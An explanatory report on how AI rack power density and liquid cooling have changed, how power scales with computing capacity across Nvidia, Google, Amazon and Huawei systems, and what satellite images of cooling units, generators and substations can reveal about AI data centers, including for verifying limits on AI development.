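# Rack power density, liquid cooling and the visibility of AI clusters

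## What is rack power density, and which parts of a data center can be seen from above?

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers and the equipment to power and cool them. The computers stand in racks, cabinets a little over two metres tall that each cover about half a square metre of floor. The room that holds the racks is the data hall. Rack power density is the electrical power that one rack draws, in kilowatts (kW). Racks outside AI commonly draw about 10 kW, while an AI rack can draw more than 100 kW, enough for 100 American homes, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. The higher figure is based on the chip maker Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 AI chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs) close together so that they can exchange data quickly.

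Nearly all the power that enters a rack turns into heat, so rack power density also measures how hard the rack is to cool. For a whole site, total power matters more than floor space, and the industry usually describes data centers by their power, as the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, notes. Satellite images show the building and the outdoor machinery that brings in power and carries off heat, but not the racks inside.

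Governments that agreed to limit AI development would need to know that no party was secretly running a large cluster of AI chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge the search for hidden clusters to be the part of such an agreement most likely to fail as the clusters that matter get smaller. Researchers, investors and neighbours also want a record of data center construction that does not rely on company announcements. For example, the developer of the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that steel structures were complete, but in the images in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, what appears to be the steel frame was still unfinished that August.

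### The path of power and heat

Electricity reaches a large site over high-voltage lines, because a higher voltage carries the same power with less current and smaller losses. Transformers at the site's substation lower the voltage to a level that local cables can distribute. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining steps, over which voltage falls and current rises. More transformers lower the supply to about 480 volts, distribution units divide it among the racks, and power supplies convert it from alternating to direct current, conventionally at 48 volts inside the rack. Converters on each tray of servers then reduce it to about 12 volts, and regulators next to the chip reduce it to about 1 volt. The current is already large at the rack, where a 100 kW load on a 48-volt supply draws about 2,100 amperes.

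Data centers also have backup power. When the grid fails, an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries with its own converters, immediately takes over until generators start. The generators usually burn diesel, and a large site may have hundreds of them. Epoch AI reports that plans for one of the Project Rainier data centers, which Amazon builds for the AI company Anthropic, include 238 generators. Some operators also generate their main supply on site with gas turbines. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, was to start on turbines and connect to the grid as it grew.

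A series of fluids carries heat out of the building. In a low-density data center, fans blow air over the chips and air conditioners cool the air. Air absorbs too little heat for a 100 kW rack, so modern AI sites use direct-to-chip liquid cooling, which pumps coolant through metal plates mounted on the chips. The warm coolant flows to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), a pump and heat exchanger that transfers the heat to the building's water loop without mixing the two liquids. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* reproduces a photograph from Google's data center in New Albany, Ohio, that shows the CDUs indoors at the front of an aisle of servers, where satellites can't see them.

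The water carries the heat on to the outdoor cooling plant. Operators choose among three main kinds of equipment:

- An air-cooled chiller makes cold water by refrigeration and uses fans to blow the heat off its coils.
- A cooling tower lets part of the water evaporate, which cools the rest as sweat cools skin. It commonly serves a separate chiller inside the building.
- A dry cooler is a radiator with fans and no refrigeration, and it works only where the water may stay warmer than the outside air.

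A hundred racks at 10 kW and ten racks at 100 kW both produce 1 megawatt (MW) of heat, which the site must release along with any heat from the cooling equipment. The amount of heat to release depends on total power, although rack density changes how the heat leaves the chips.

### Units of power and computing

The machinery outdoors serves more than the chips, so analysts distinguish several measures of power. In Epoch AI's breakdown, each measure includes the one before it. Server power includes the power drawn by the GPUs and the other parts of the servers. IT power adds storage, network switches and management computers. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

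Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation for its public database of AI data centers, sets IT power at 1.14 times server power. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better evidence. A site whose servers draw 100 MW would therefore have an IT power of 114 MW and a facility power of about 137 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2, or about 160 MW at 1.4.

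PUE usually means an annual average unless it is labeled "peak". The US Department of Energy's *Cooling Water Efficiency Opportunities for Federal Data Centers* defines it as the energy a facility uses in a year divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. A site that uses 1,090 gigawatt-hours, including 1,000 for IT equipment, has a PUE of 1.09, which was Google's average for 2025. Peak PUE tends to be higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days, and operators size their substations and cooling plants for the peak.

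Outsiders know the ratio of facility power to IT power only roughly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put it at typically about 1.3, and Epoch AI later gave a range of 1.2 to 1.5 across 99 sites. Even if an observer knew a site's facility power exactly, the highest IT power consistent with that range would be 25% above the lowest. Ostrovsky notes that the chips take less than half of facility power, and the factors in the database are consistent with this. For servers like those in the NVL72, IT power is 1.74 times chip power, so at a peak PUE of 1.2 the chips account for 48% of facility power.

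Two sites with the same power can differ widely in computing capacity, because some chips do more per watt than others. Capacity is commonly measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, which Epoch AI puts at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that speed, but it assumes sparsity, a way of skipping some of the arithmetic that most AI work does not use. A newer chip that performs 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on the same basis counts as about 2.5 H100e, so a cluster of 40,000 such chips has a capacity of about 100,000 H100e.

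### Three features visible from above

From above, a data hall is a large building with a flat, often pale roof, like many warehouses and factories. Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centers by their combination of outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators, and a substation.

Cooling units are rectangular boxes around the building or on its roof, with fans on top that sometimes appear as dark holes. Cooling towers have a few large fans. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Air-cooled chillers look more like shipping containers and have many small fans, 24 to a unit at Stargate Abilene. Counting fans that small requires an image in which each pixel covers about 30 centimetres of ground or less. In the Federation of American Scientists' experience, 50-centimetre pixels are enough to recognise most of the other equipment.

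Backup generators appear as thin, evenly spaced rectangles in rows along the walls of the hall. Unlike chillers, they have no visible fans, though their upright exhaust stacks may show. Gas turbines that supply the main power are larger and have round stacks.

In the United States, a substation is usually an open grey lot with box-shaped transformers, steel frames and thin metal conductors, and power lines often lead to it. Operators in China often enclose the substation in a plain rectangular building with cables coming out of it, and those in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates may also put it indoors. Where cables run underground, the connection between the substation and the data hall may not be visible from above.

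The Federation of American Scientists identified three substations, backup generators, gas turbines, cooling towers and air-cooled chillers at Colossus, the data center of Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee. It says the white-roofed main building might not be identifiable without them. A warehouse of the same size has little of this equipment and has trucks and loading bays along its edges.

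Any one of these features can be misleading on its own. A substation next to a data hall may serve the neighbours, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use air-cooled chillers too, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. Some data centers also lack one of these features. The standard building of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less workable as density rises.

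### Floor area per unit of computing

The building itself is also measurable from above, and the floor that a given amount of computing needs depends on two quantities:

floor area per H100e = (watts per H100e) ÷ (watts per square metre)

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a cluster of 10,000 H100e that draws about 10 MW and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres. That is 1,000 watts per H100e and 5,000 watts per square metre, so each H100e takes up 0.2 square metres. The developer of the Ajman site announced 20 data halls of 5 MW each on a footprint of 100,000 square metres, or 1,000 watts per square metre. At that density, each H100e would need one square metre. The comparison is rough, since the Ajman footprint may include more than the building. Dividing watts per H100e by watts per square metre gives the area per H100e only if both figures count the same power (IT or facility) and the area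 refers to the same floor space throughout.

Rack power density differs from watts per square metre of building. An NVL72 draws 100 kW on a base of half a square metre, or 200,000 watts per square metre, which is 40 times the density of the 2,000-square-metre building described above. The building's figure is lower because its area also includes aisles, CDUs and rooms for electrical equipment. An operator who installs denser racks but spaces them further apart may not increase the building's watts per square metre.

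More efficient chips and a denser floor can shrink a building by the same amount, but they have different effects outdoors. The table starts from the cluster of 10,000 H100e and changes each factor separately, then both together.

| Cluster of 10,000 H100e | Watts per H100e | Watts per square metre | Power | Floor area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10 MW | 2,000 m² |
| Chips twice as efficient | 500 | 5,000 | 5 MW | 1,000 m² |
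| Floor twice as dense | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 MW | 1,000 m² |
| Both changes | 500 | 10,000 | 5 MW | 500 m² |

In this example, efficient chips and a dense floor each lead to a building of 1,000 square metres. With efficient chips, the site needs about half the substation capacity, backup power and cooling. With a dense floor, it needs as much of all three as before, but around a building half the size. An analyst who attributed every small building to denser racks would look for outdoor equipment that a site with efficient chips does not have. New hardware generations often bring both changes at once, so the two effects are easy to confuse.

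### Finding and sizing

Rack density can affect two tasks differently: finding a data center, which means recognizing that a site is one, and sizing it, which means estimating its power and computing capacity. Denser racks can fit in a smaller building, which is easier to overlook, but if the building's power is unchanged, its cooling units still have to release the same amount of heat.

The search for a data center seldom begins with an image. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably pick out even very large data centers without some idea of where to look, because the buildings can be too generic. Epoch AI usually starts from news reports, company announcements and other databases. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's staff searched images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land,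 and saw that the buildings there matched those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

To estimate a data center's computing capacity, analysts first estimate its power, chiefly by counting and measuring cooling units, and then convert power into computing with an assumption about the chips. A photograph of the roof doesn't contain the information needed for the second step. An IT power of 100 MW corresponds to 100,000 H100e if each needs 1,000 watts, and to 200,000 if each needs 500. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on computing power and AI policy, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use, partly because the number of chips, their type and their power draw are all hard to extract. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that images cannot show the chips, but defends their use for checking visible infrastructure and making broad estimates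 of capacity.

The Amazon buildings in Mississippi were quick to recognise because their design was familiar, but the standard Amazon building's cooling system is hard to analyse from above, and Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover it.

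## Why did racks go from about 10 kW to over 100 kW?

In 2021 a typical rack drew about 7 kW. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) puts racks in the next generation of AI data centers at up to 130 kW, nearly 19 times as much. This compares a leading AI product with an ordinary rack, so it overstates how much any one kind of machine has changed.

Racks of Nvidia's H100 chips came in between. The standard server for the H100, the DGX H100, holds eight chips and draws up to 10.2 kW, so a rack of four can draw about 41 kW. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Только одна стойка ускорителей Nvidia Kyber Ultra NVL576 будет потреблять 600 кВт* (2026), gives 40 kW for racks of that generation.

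The GB200 NVL72 then roughly tripled the figure. The server maker Supermicro lists an operating power of 125 to 135 kW for its version, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* gives up to 120 kW, "give or take". The GB300 NVL72 has the same layout but uses GPUs that draw more power. TechRadar puts each GPU at 1,400 watts, each general-purpose processor (CPU) at 300 watts, and the memory at 200 watts per CPU socket. For 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, that comes to 119 kW, not counting the switches, network cards and conversion losses. A range of 120 to 140 kW covers both racks.

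Nvidia is now shipping the successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72. Production shipments began in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, and brought in nearly $20 billion that quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC* reports that Ian Buck, an Nvidia executive, later said the company was producing more than 1,000 of the racks a month.

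The power of a Vera Rubin rack is less certain because Nvidia's product page doesn't list it. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for 227 kW per rack. The personal blog Manish AI gives a range of 187 to 227 kW, but the lower figure deserves less weight because it has no firmer source. Nvidia states that a 100 MW site can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs if it uses Nvidia's site design with the MaxLPS option. Those GPUs would fill 556 racks, which leaves at most 180 kW for each, even if nothing else on the site used power. The 227 kW is therefore probably the maximum the cooling must handle, not the average draw of a rack in a large cluster.

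| Rack | Period | GPUs | Power per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rack | 2021 | none | about 7 kW |
| Four DGX H100 servers | from 2022 | 32 | about 40 kW |
| GB200 and GB300 NVL72 | from about 2025 | 72 | 120–140 kW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | from 2026 | 72 | up to 227 kW |
| Kyber, as announced in March 2025 | planned for 2027 | 144 | 600 kW |

### Hotter chips, and more of them in a rack

For decades, chipmakers could shrink transistors and fit more of them on a chip without raising its total power. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, has ended, and *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki, 2026) describes power delivery and heat as the binding limits today. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The survey lists Nvidia's B200, the GPU in the GB200 rack, at up to 1,200 watts, its successor, the B300, at 1,400, and AMD's MI400X at 1,600.

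Part of that growth comes from counting two pieces of silicon as one chip. A chipmaking machine can print only a limited area at a time, and a GPU of the H100's generation is a single piece of silicon close to that limit. Blackwell and Rubin GPUs each join two such pieces in one package, according to the trade publication DatacenterDynamics, so a B200 draws more power than an H100, though less per piece of silicon.

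Higher power per GPU accounts for less than half of the increase from 40 kW to 132 kW per rack. The number of GPUs in the rack rose from 32 to 72, a factor of 2.25, while the power of each rose from 700 to 1,200 watts, a factor of 1.7. The Vera Rubin rack still holds 72 GPUs, so its entire increase over the 132 kW rack comes from the power of the GPUs and the parts around them.

Nvidia put 72 GPUs into one rack because large AI models don't fit on one GPU. Operators split a model across many chips, which must exchange intermediate results at every step of the calculation and are idle while they wait for data. Within a rack, the GPUs exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink, which is much faster than the network between racks. According to Nvidia, a Rubin GPU has 3 terabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth, nearly seven times its network bandwidth of 0.45 terabytes a second.

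At these speeds, an electrical signal fades within a metre or two of copper. Optical fibre reaches much further, but each end needs a device that converts between electricity and light, and those devices cost money and draw power. When Nvidia launched the GB200 in March 2024, its chief executive Jensen Huang said optical links would have used 20 kW per rack. Copper saved that power but required all 72 GPUs to be within reach of the same cables.

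### Inside an NVL72 rack

Rack equipment comes in standard heights, and one rack unit (1U) is 44 millimetres. The GB200 NVL72 has 18 compute trays, each 1U high with four GPUs and two CPUs. Nine switch trays sit between the compute trays, with ten on one side and eight on the other, which keeps the cables short. The switches connect every GPU to every other at 1.8 terabytes a second per GPU, or 130 terabytes a second for the rack.

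The rack has eight power shelves that can each supply 33 kW, or 264 kW in all. Supermicro rates the set at 132 kW because four shelves are enough to run the rack and the other four are spares, so an analyst who added up all eight would overestimate the rack's power by a factor of two. GIGABYTE, another server maker, lists four shelves of 110 kW for the Vera Rubin rack in its *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. If half of those are spares too, the usable supply is 220 kW, close to Supermicro's cooling figure.

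Supermicro's rack is 2.24 metres tall and takes up 0.64 square metres of floor, slightly more than an ordinary rack does. At the launch, Huang gave the weight as 3,000 pounds, about 1.4 tonnes. That is more than two tonnes per square metre under the rack, so an older building may need a stronger floor to hold a row of these racks.

Liquid removes most of the heat from a GB200 rack, and air removes the rest. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which also builds the NVL72, divides the 132 kW into 115 kW for liquid and 17 kW for air. Liquid cools the GPUs, CPUs and switch chips, while fans cool smaller parts such as the power supplies and drives. That 17 kW is more heat than an ordinary rack produces in total, so a hall full of these machines still needs substantial air conditioning.

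Vera Rubin eliminates that remainder. Mitchell (2026) reports in *NVIDIA's Rubin servers ditch fans for liquid cooling* that every chip and networking component in the Vera Rubin servers is liquid-cooled and that they have no fans. Nvidia says the busbar, the metal rail that distributes current inside the rack, is also liquid-cooled in the new design.

### Why air falls short

A stream of air or water carries heat at a rate that depends on how much of it flows and how much it warms up:

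heat (watts) = heat capacity per unit volume × flow × temperature rise

Warming a cubic metre of air by one degree takes about 1,200 joules. Warming the same volume of water by one degree takes about 4.2 million, roughly 3,500 times as much. For a rack that produces 132 kW, with air that warms by 15 degrees on its way through, the flow has to be

132,000 ÷ (1,200 × 15) ≈ 7.3 cubic metres of air a second.

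Water that warms by only 10 degrees does the same job with

132,000 ÷ (4,200 × 10) ≈ 3.1 litres a second,

where 4,200 joules is the figure for one litre. A pipe a few centimetres wide can carry that.

The air would have to enter through the front of the rack, which measures about 1.3 square metres. It would average 5.5 metres a second if the whole front were open, and faster in practice because the trays block most of the opening. Fan power grows with the cube of the flow through the same passages, so doubling the flow takes about eight times the power. A 132 kW rack needs 13 times the flow of a 10 kW rack, which would take about 2,300 times the fan power in passages of the same size. Designers could widen the passages, but then fewer servers would fit.

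Moving enough air through the building is a similar problem. A hundred such racks would need 730 cubic metres of air a second, enough to replace all the air in a hall measuring 50 by 40 by 5 metres every 14 seconds.

Liquid cooling also takes up less space around the chip. Air absorbs heat slowly, so an air-cooled chip needs a tall block of metal fins. The DGX H100 is 8U high for eight GPUs. At that density, 72 GPUs would need 72U. GIGABYTE's Vera Rubin rack has only 48U, so the rest would have to go in a second cabinet, which the copper could not easily reach. Liquid-cooled plates are thin enough to fit four GPUs in a 1U tray. Nvidia therefore needed liquid cooling for the NVL72 partly to remove the heat and partly to place the chips close enough together.

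### Where air reaches its limit

Published limits for air cooling range from about 20 to 100 kW per rack. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) puts the limit at roughly 20 to 30 kW, beyond which the airflow becomes impractical. Yet the DGX H100 is air-cooled, and a rack of four exceeds 40 kW. Cruzes's range describes where air cooling stops being convenient in a normal data hall, but engineers can make it work at higher densities.

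The airflow a rack needs depends heavily on how much the air is allowed to warm as it passes through. With a rise of 15 degrees, a 30 kW rack needs 1.7 cubic metres of air a second and a 100 kW rack needs 5.6. With a rise of 25 degrees, the 100 kW rack needs only 3.3, but the air leaves much hotter and the servers have to tolerate that.

Definitions of air cooling also differ. Some operators fit a rear-door heat exchanger, a radiator on the back of the rack with chilled water running through it. Fans still blow air over the chips, but the water takes the heat from the air within a metre or so. People who count this as air cooling give much higher limits than those who mean a hall where air carries the heat all the way to the air conditioners.

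A dense rack can also use cooling air meant for half-empty neighbours, but this doesn't work when every rack in the row is full. Many operators of air-cooled halls take advantage of this by putting one or two DGX servers in a rack instead of four.

### How direct-to-chip cooling works

The metal plates on the chips, called cold plates, are usually copper, and a thin layer of heat-conducting paste fills the gap beneath them. Coolant flows through narrow channels inside each plate. Narrow channels give the coolant more metal to touch, but they resist the flow, so the pump must push harder. The coolant is typically water with additives against corrosion and bacteria. Hoses bring it to each tray from a vertical pipe at the back of the rack, and a second pipe returns it to the CDU.

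The pumps need little power. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an advanced design needs 50 to 100 watts of pumping for each 10 kW of servers. Most of that power pushes coolant through pipes and fittings, and only about 3 watts pushes it through the cold plates. At that rate, a 132 kW rack would need 0.7 to 1.3 kW for pumping.

The coolant can be warm. Zhang and colleagues give 20 to 45 °C as the usual range for water entering the servers, and Nvidia specifies 45 °C for Vera Rubin, whose cold plates use very fine channels. Hotter coolant lets dry coolers work in hotter weather. The chip limits how hot the coolant can be, because it must stay hotter than the coolant for heat to flow, but below the temperature at which it slows down or fails. Better cold plates reduce the temperature difference between chip and coolant. Zhang and colleagues describe a laboratory design whose microscopic etched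 channels removed up to 3,000 watts per square centimetre.

For the GB200 rack, Supermicro offers a 250 kW CDU that takes up 4U inside the rack and a 1.3 MW CDU that stands in the row and could serve nine racks. By September 2026 it had begun shipping Vera Rubin racks with 1.8 MW CDUs, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026). One of these could cool seven racks at 227 kW each.

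Supermicro also sells a version for buildings without a water supply for cooling. A liquid-to-air unit of 180 or 240 kW takes the heat from the coolant and blows it into the room through a large radiator. The building's air conditioners must then remove all 132 kW, as they would with air-cooled servers, although the air can move more slowly through the wide radiator than it would past the chips. An operator could therefore put a few NVL72 racks into an older air-cooled data center without replacing the cooling plant, if that plant had enough spare capacity. This means that air-cooled machinery outside a building does not rule out liquid-cooled racks inside it.

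### The 600 kW rack

In March 2025 Huang announced a rack called Kyber for the second half of 2027. "Each rack is 600kW," he said, DatacenterDynamics reported. Zhang and colleagues note that projections of 500 to 600 kW have become increasingly common. Nvidia's plans have changed enough since the announcement that 600 kW is no longer a reliable figure for its next rack.

Nvidia's naming makes the changes hard to follow. Nvidia first called the Kyber system the Rubin Ultra NVL576 because it has 144 packages with four pieces of silicon each. It also counted pieces of silicon when it named the first Vera Rubin rack NVL144, then went back to counting packages and renamed that rack NVL72. NVL576 now refers to a group of eight racks, and NVL144 refers to the single Kyber rack, which has 144 packages. An older article about the "Vera Rubin NVL144" describes the 72-GPU rack that is shipping today.

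Tom's Hardware put the four-piece Rubin Ultra at 3,600 watts per package, so 144 of them would draw 518 kW, which is consistent with a 600 kW rack. In mid-2026, however, Nvidia replaced that chip with a two-piece version because of manufacturing difficulties, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026). A rack with 144 two-piece packages similar to today's Rubin would draw about twice as much power as the Vera Rubin rack, or up to roughly 450 kW, though this figure is an extrapolation.

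The rack may also be late. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had slipped to 2028 because of problems with the circuit board that replaces the copper cables between the GPUs and the switches. The board has 78 layers and an area of nearly one square metre. A version with cables would need more than 20,000 of them. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware, "Our roadmap is intact," but did not say which roadmap it meant. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said in November that the roadmap was on track. The two accounts conflict, and no Kyber rack has shipped yet to show which is right.

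SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had abandoned a stopgap of two NVL72 racks bolted back to back, because its largest customers did not want to run two cabinets as one machine. If the report is right, the largest group of GPUs connected by copper in 2027 will still have 72 GPUs. *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026) describes the eight-rack NVL576, which connects its racks with optical links built into the switch packages. If those links become cheap and reliable, Nvidia could enlarge the group by adding racks, which would weaken one of the main reasons to pack each rack more tightly.

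Power equipment is another obstacle to denser racks. The GB200 rack uses eight power shelves, including spares, to supply 132 kW, and they take up 8U. A 600 kW rack built the same way would need 36 shelves, which would fill three quarters of a 48U rack. It would also draw 12,500 amperes at 48 volts. At 800 volts it would draw only 750 amperes, which much thinner conductors can carry. Nvidia therefore plans to supply Kyber with 800-volt direct current, which StorageReview says is more efficient and uses less material than the usual alternating current.

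With 800-volt supply, the equipment that converts alternating current can move out of the rack, which frees space for computers but takes up floor space elsewhere. Nvidia has shown Kyber with a companion cabinet, or sidecar, for supporting equipment. If the sidecar were as wide as the rack, 600 kW would take up the floor space of two cabinets, an average of 300 kW per cabinet.

### How common are 100 kW racks?

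Most data centers have no racks of this kind. In its 2024 annual survey of operators, the Uptime Institute found that the average rack drew less than 8 kW and that most facilities had no rack above 30 kW. AI racks have multiplied since, but they raise the average slowly. A site with 1,000 racks of 8 kW each doubles its IT power by adding 60 NVL72 racks, but its average rises only to 15 kW per rack.

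Even clusters built from the densest racks include less dense ones. GIGABYTE's standard unit for Vera Rubin combines eight compute racks, which hold 576 GPUs, with 12 management racks. At 227 kW each, the compute racks draw 1.8 MW, which averages 91 kW across all 20 racks before counting the management racks' own power. Nvidia also sells a more compact factory-built system, DSX POD, with seven Vera Rubin racks. Buck said it could be running 14 days after delivery to a prepared site. The site would have to supply up to 1.6 MW for the racks alone.

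Some of the largest AI systems use less than 100 kW per rack. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and announced in April 2025 that a group of 9,216 seventh-generation chips would draw nearly 10 MW. Google puts 64 of them in a liquid-cooled rack, so the group fills 144 racks at about 70 kW each. Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki list the same chip at 157 watts, which seems too low. At that power, 9,216 chips would draw only 1.4 MW, and the other hardware in the servers could hardly account for the difference.

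Amazon's Trainium2, the chip in Project Rainier, is air-cooled. Amazon links 64 of the chips across two racks. SemiAnalysis has estimated about 500 watts per chip, so the 32 chips in each rack would draw about 16 kW, not counting the other server parts. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs also come in air-cooled eight-GPU servers, for customers whose buildings cannot support an NVL72.

The Chinese company Huawei went furthest in the other direction. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 AI chips, more than five times as many as an NVL72, and spreads them over 12 racks, with four more for the switches. Optical links connect the chips because copper could not cover the distance. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that the whole system draws 559 kW, or about 35 kW for each of the 16 racks. Huawei's chips are each weaker than Nvidia's, so it used more of them and accepted a higher power bill.

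An IT power of 100 MW could thus mean about 760 NVL72 racks or nearly 2,900 of Huawei's, if the racks drew all of it.

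## Does the same computing now need a smaller substation?

Those 760 NVL72 racks and 2,900 Huawei racks would need equally large substations, because the transformers and cables have to carry the site's peak power, however many racks share it. Nvidia's (2023) design guide for clusters of DGX H100 servers lists three layouts for a group of 32 servers, with one, two or four per rack. Power per rack rises from 10.2 to 40.8 kW, but the group draws 326.4 kW in all three.

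What the substation has to carry is

facility power = H100e × IT power per H100e × peak PUE.

Rack power density does not appear in this formula, so a dense cluster needs a smaller substation only if its chips use fewer watts for the same computing or its cooling and electrical losses are lower.

### Power for 100,000 H100e

With H100 chips, this much computing takes 12,500 DGX H100 servers of eight chips each. Nvidia's design guide treats the full 10.2 kW as each server's average power, because the servers run at or near full load on AI work. Together, the servers therefore draw 127.5 MW. Multiplying by 1.14, Epoch AI's factor for other IT equipment, gives a total IT power of 145 MW.

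Nvidia's documents allow a check on both inputs. In the design guide, the servers produce 89.83% of the heat in a full cluster, which implies a factor of 1.11 and an IT power of 142 MW. Nvidia's user guide for the server gives a heat output equivalent to 11.3 kW, but this is probably an error, because a server cannot release more heat than the power it draws, and the design guide's heat figure matches a draw of 10.2 kW. If 11.3 kW were right, the cluster would need 161 MW.

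Nvidia lists 720 petaflops (720 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) on 8-bit numbers for the GB200 NVL72. Halving that to remove sparsity and dividing by 72 gives 5 petaflops per GPU, or 2.53 H100e. The cluster then needs about 39,600 GPUs in 550 racks. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) gives a figure of 132 kW per rack, so the racks draw 73 MW, and IT power comes to 83 MW.

That works out at 2.09 kW of IT power per GPU. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* specifies 1.2 MW for a unit of eight GB200 racks, or 2.08 kW per GPU. A close match is expected because Epoch AI took its factor of 1.14 partly from Nvidia's reference design for this rack. Schneider Electric, an equipment supplier, allows 2.14 kW per GPU in *7392 kW, Tier III, ANSI, Chilled Water, Liquid-Cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB200)* (2025), its design for three clusters of 1,152 GPUs each. Using that figure would raise the total to 85 MW.

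By this measure, the next rack, the GB300 NVL72, did not reduce the power needed. Nvidia lists the same 8-bit speed for it, and HPE puts its power at 132 to 140 kW, so the cluster needs 83 to 88 MW. The newer chip's gain is in 4-bit arithmetic, where the rack's speed without sparsity rises from 720 to 1,080 petaflops.

Vera Rubin uses far less power for the same 8-bit computing. Nvidia rates each Rubin GPU at 17.5 petaflops without sparsity, or 8.84 H100e, so 158 racks are enough. At 227 kW per rack, the maximum Supermicro's cooling design allows for, IT power is 41 MW. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown*, from the trade site Hashrate Index, lists two power settings of about 190 and 230 kW, which would mean 34 or 41 MW. Nvidia's figure of 40,000 GPUs on a 100 MW site implies 28 MW, but Nvidia does not specify whether the 100 MW is IT or facility power.

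| System | Power per rack | IT power per H100e | IT power for 100,000 H100e | Facility power at peak PUE 1.4 | Facility power at peak PUE 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100, four per rack | 41 kW | 1.45 kW | 145 MW | 203 MW | 174 MW |
| GB200 NVL72 | 132 kW | 0.83 kW | 83 MW | 116 MW | 99 MW |
| GB300 NVL72, upper figure | 140 kW | 0.88 kW | 88 MW | 123 MW | 105 MW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, upper figure | 227 kW | 0.41 kW | 41 MW | 57 MW | 49 MW |

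The saving from Vera Rubin depends on the kind of arithmetic. On 16-bit numbers, an H100 reaches 0.99 petaflops without sparsity, according to Nvidia's data sheet, and a Rubin GPU reaches 4. A Rubin GPU therefore matches about four H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with nearly nine in 8-bit. A cluster with the 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s would need 89 MW with Vera Rubin racks at 227 kW each, slightly more than with GB200 racks. Epoch AI measures computing in 8-bit operations because, as far as it knows, most of the largest training runs use them.

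### Chips or liquid cooling?

Nvidia's air-cooled Blackwell servers help separate the effect of the chips from that of the cooling. M Computers' *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* (2025), a reseller's slide deck, lists the air-cooled DGX B300, which has eight GPUs, at about 14.5 kW and 72 petaflops for training. If that speed assumes sparsity, as Nvidia's headline figures usually do, each GPU equals 2.27 H100e and the running example needs 91 MW of IT power.

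Switching from the H100 to this server therefore saves 54 MW without any liquid cooling. The liquid-cooled GB300 rack, which uses GPUs of the same generation, saves another 3 to 8 MW. According to Nvidia, a rack filled with four of the air-cooled servers draws about 56 kW, less than half as much as an NVL72. Most of the reduction since the H100 comes from the chips, so an operator could get it without ever installing a 100 kW rack.

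Part of the remaining difference is fan power. Fans inside a server count as IT equipment, while the pumps that replace them usually count as cooling, so the switch can raise a site's PUE even as its total power falls. Suppose a site uses 100 MW for IT, including 8 MW for server fans, and 30 MW for overhead, which gives a peak PUE of 1.30. If the operator replaces the fans with 1 MW of pumps and changes nothing else, IT power falls to 92 MW and overhead rises to 31 MW. Total power falls from 130 MW to 123 MW, but peak PUE rises to 1.34.

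### When liquid cooling lowers the overhead

For the GB200 cluster, lowering peak PUE from 1.4 to 1.2 would save 17 MW. Liquid cooling can save that much if it lets the operator avoid refrigeration on the hottest days.

In hot weather, an air-cooled chiller uses very roughly one unit of electricity to move three units of heat. Cooling an entire site this way adds about 0.33 to its peak PUE, and electrical losses and lighting can bring the total to about 1.4. A dry cooler uses electricity equal to a few percent of the heat it releases. If dry coolers handle the 87% of a GB200 rack's heat that the liquid carries and chillers handle the rest, the same rough arithmetic gives a peak PUE a little under 1.2.

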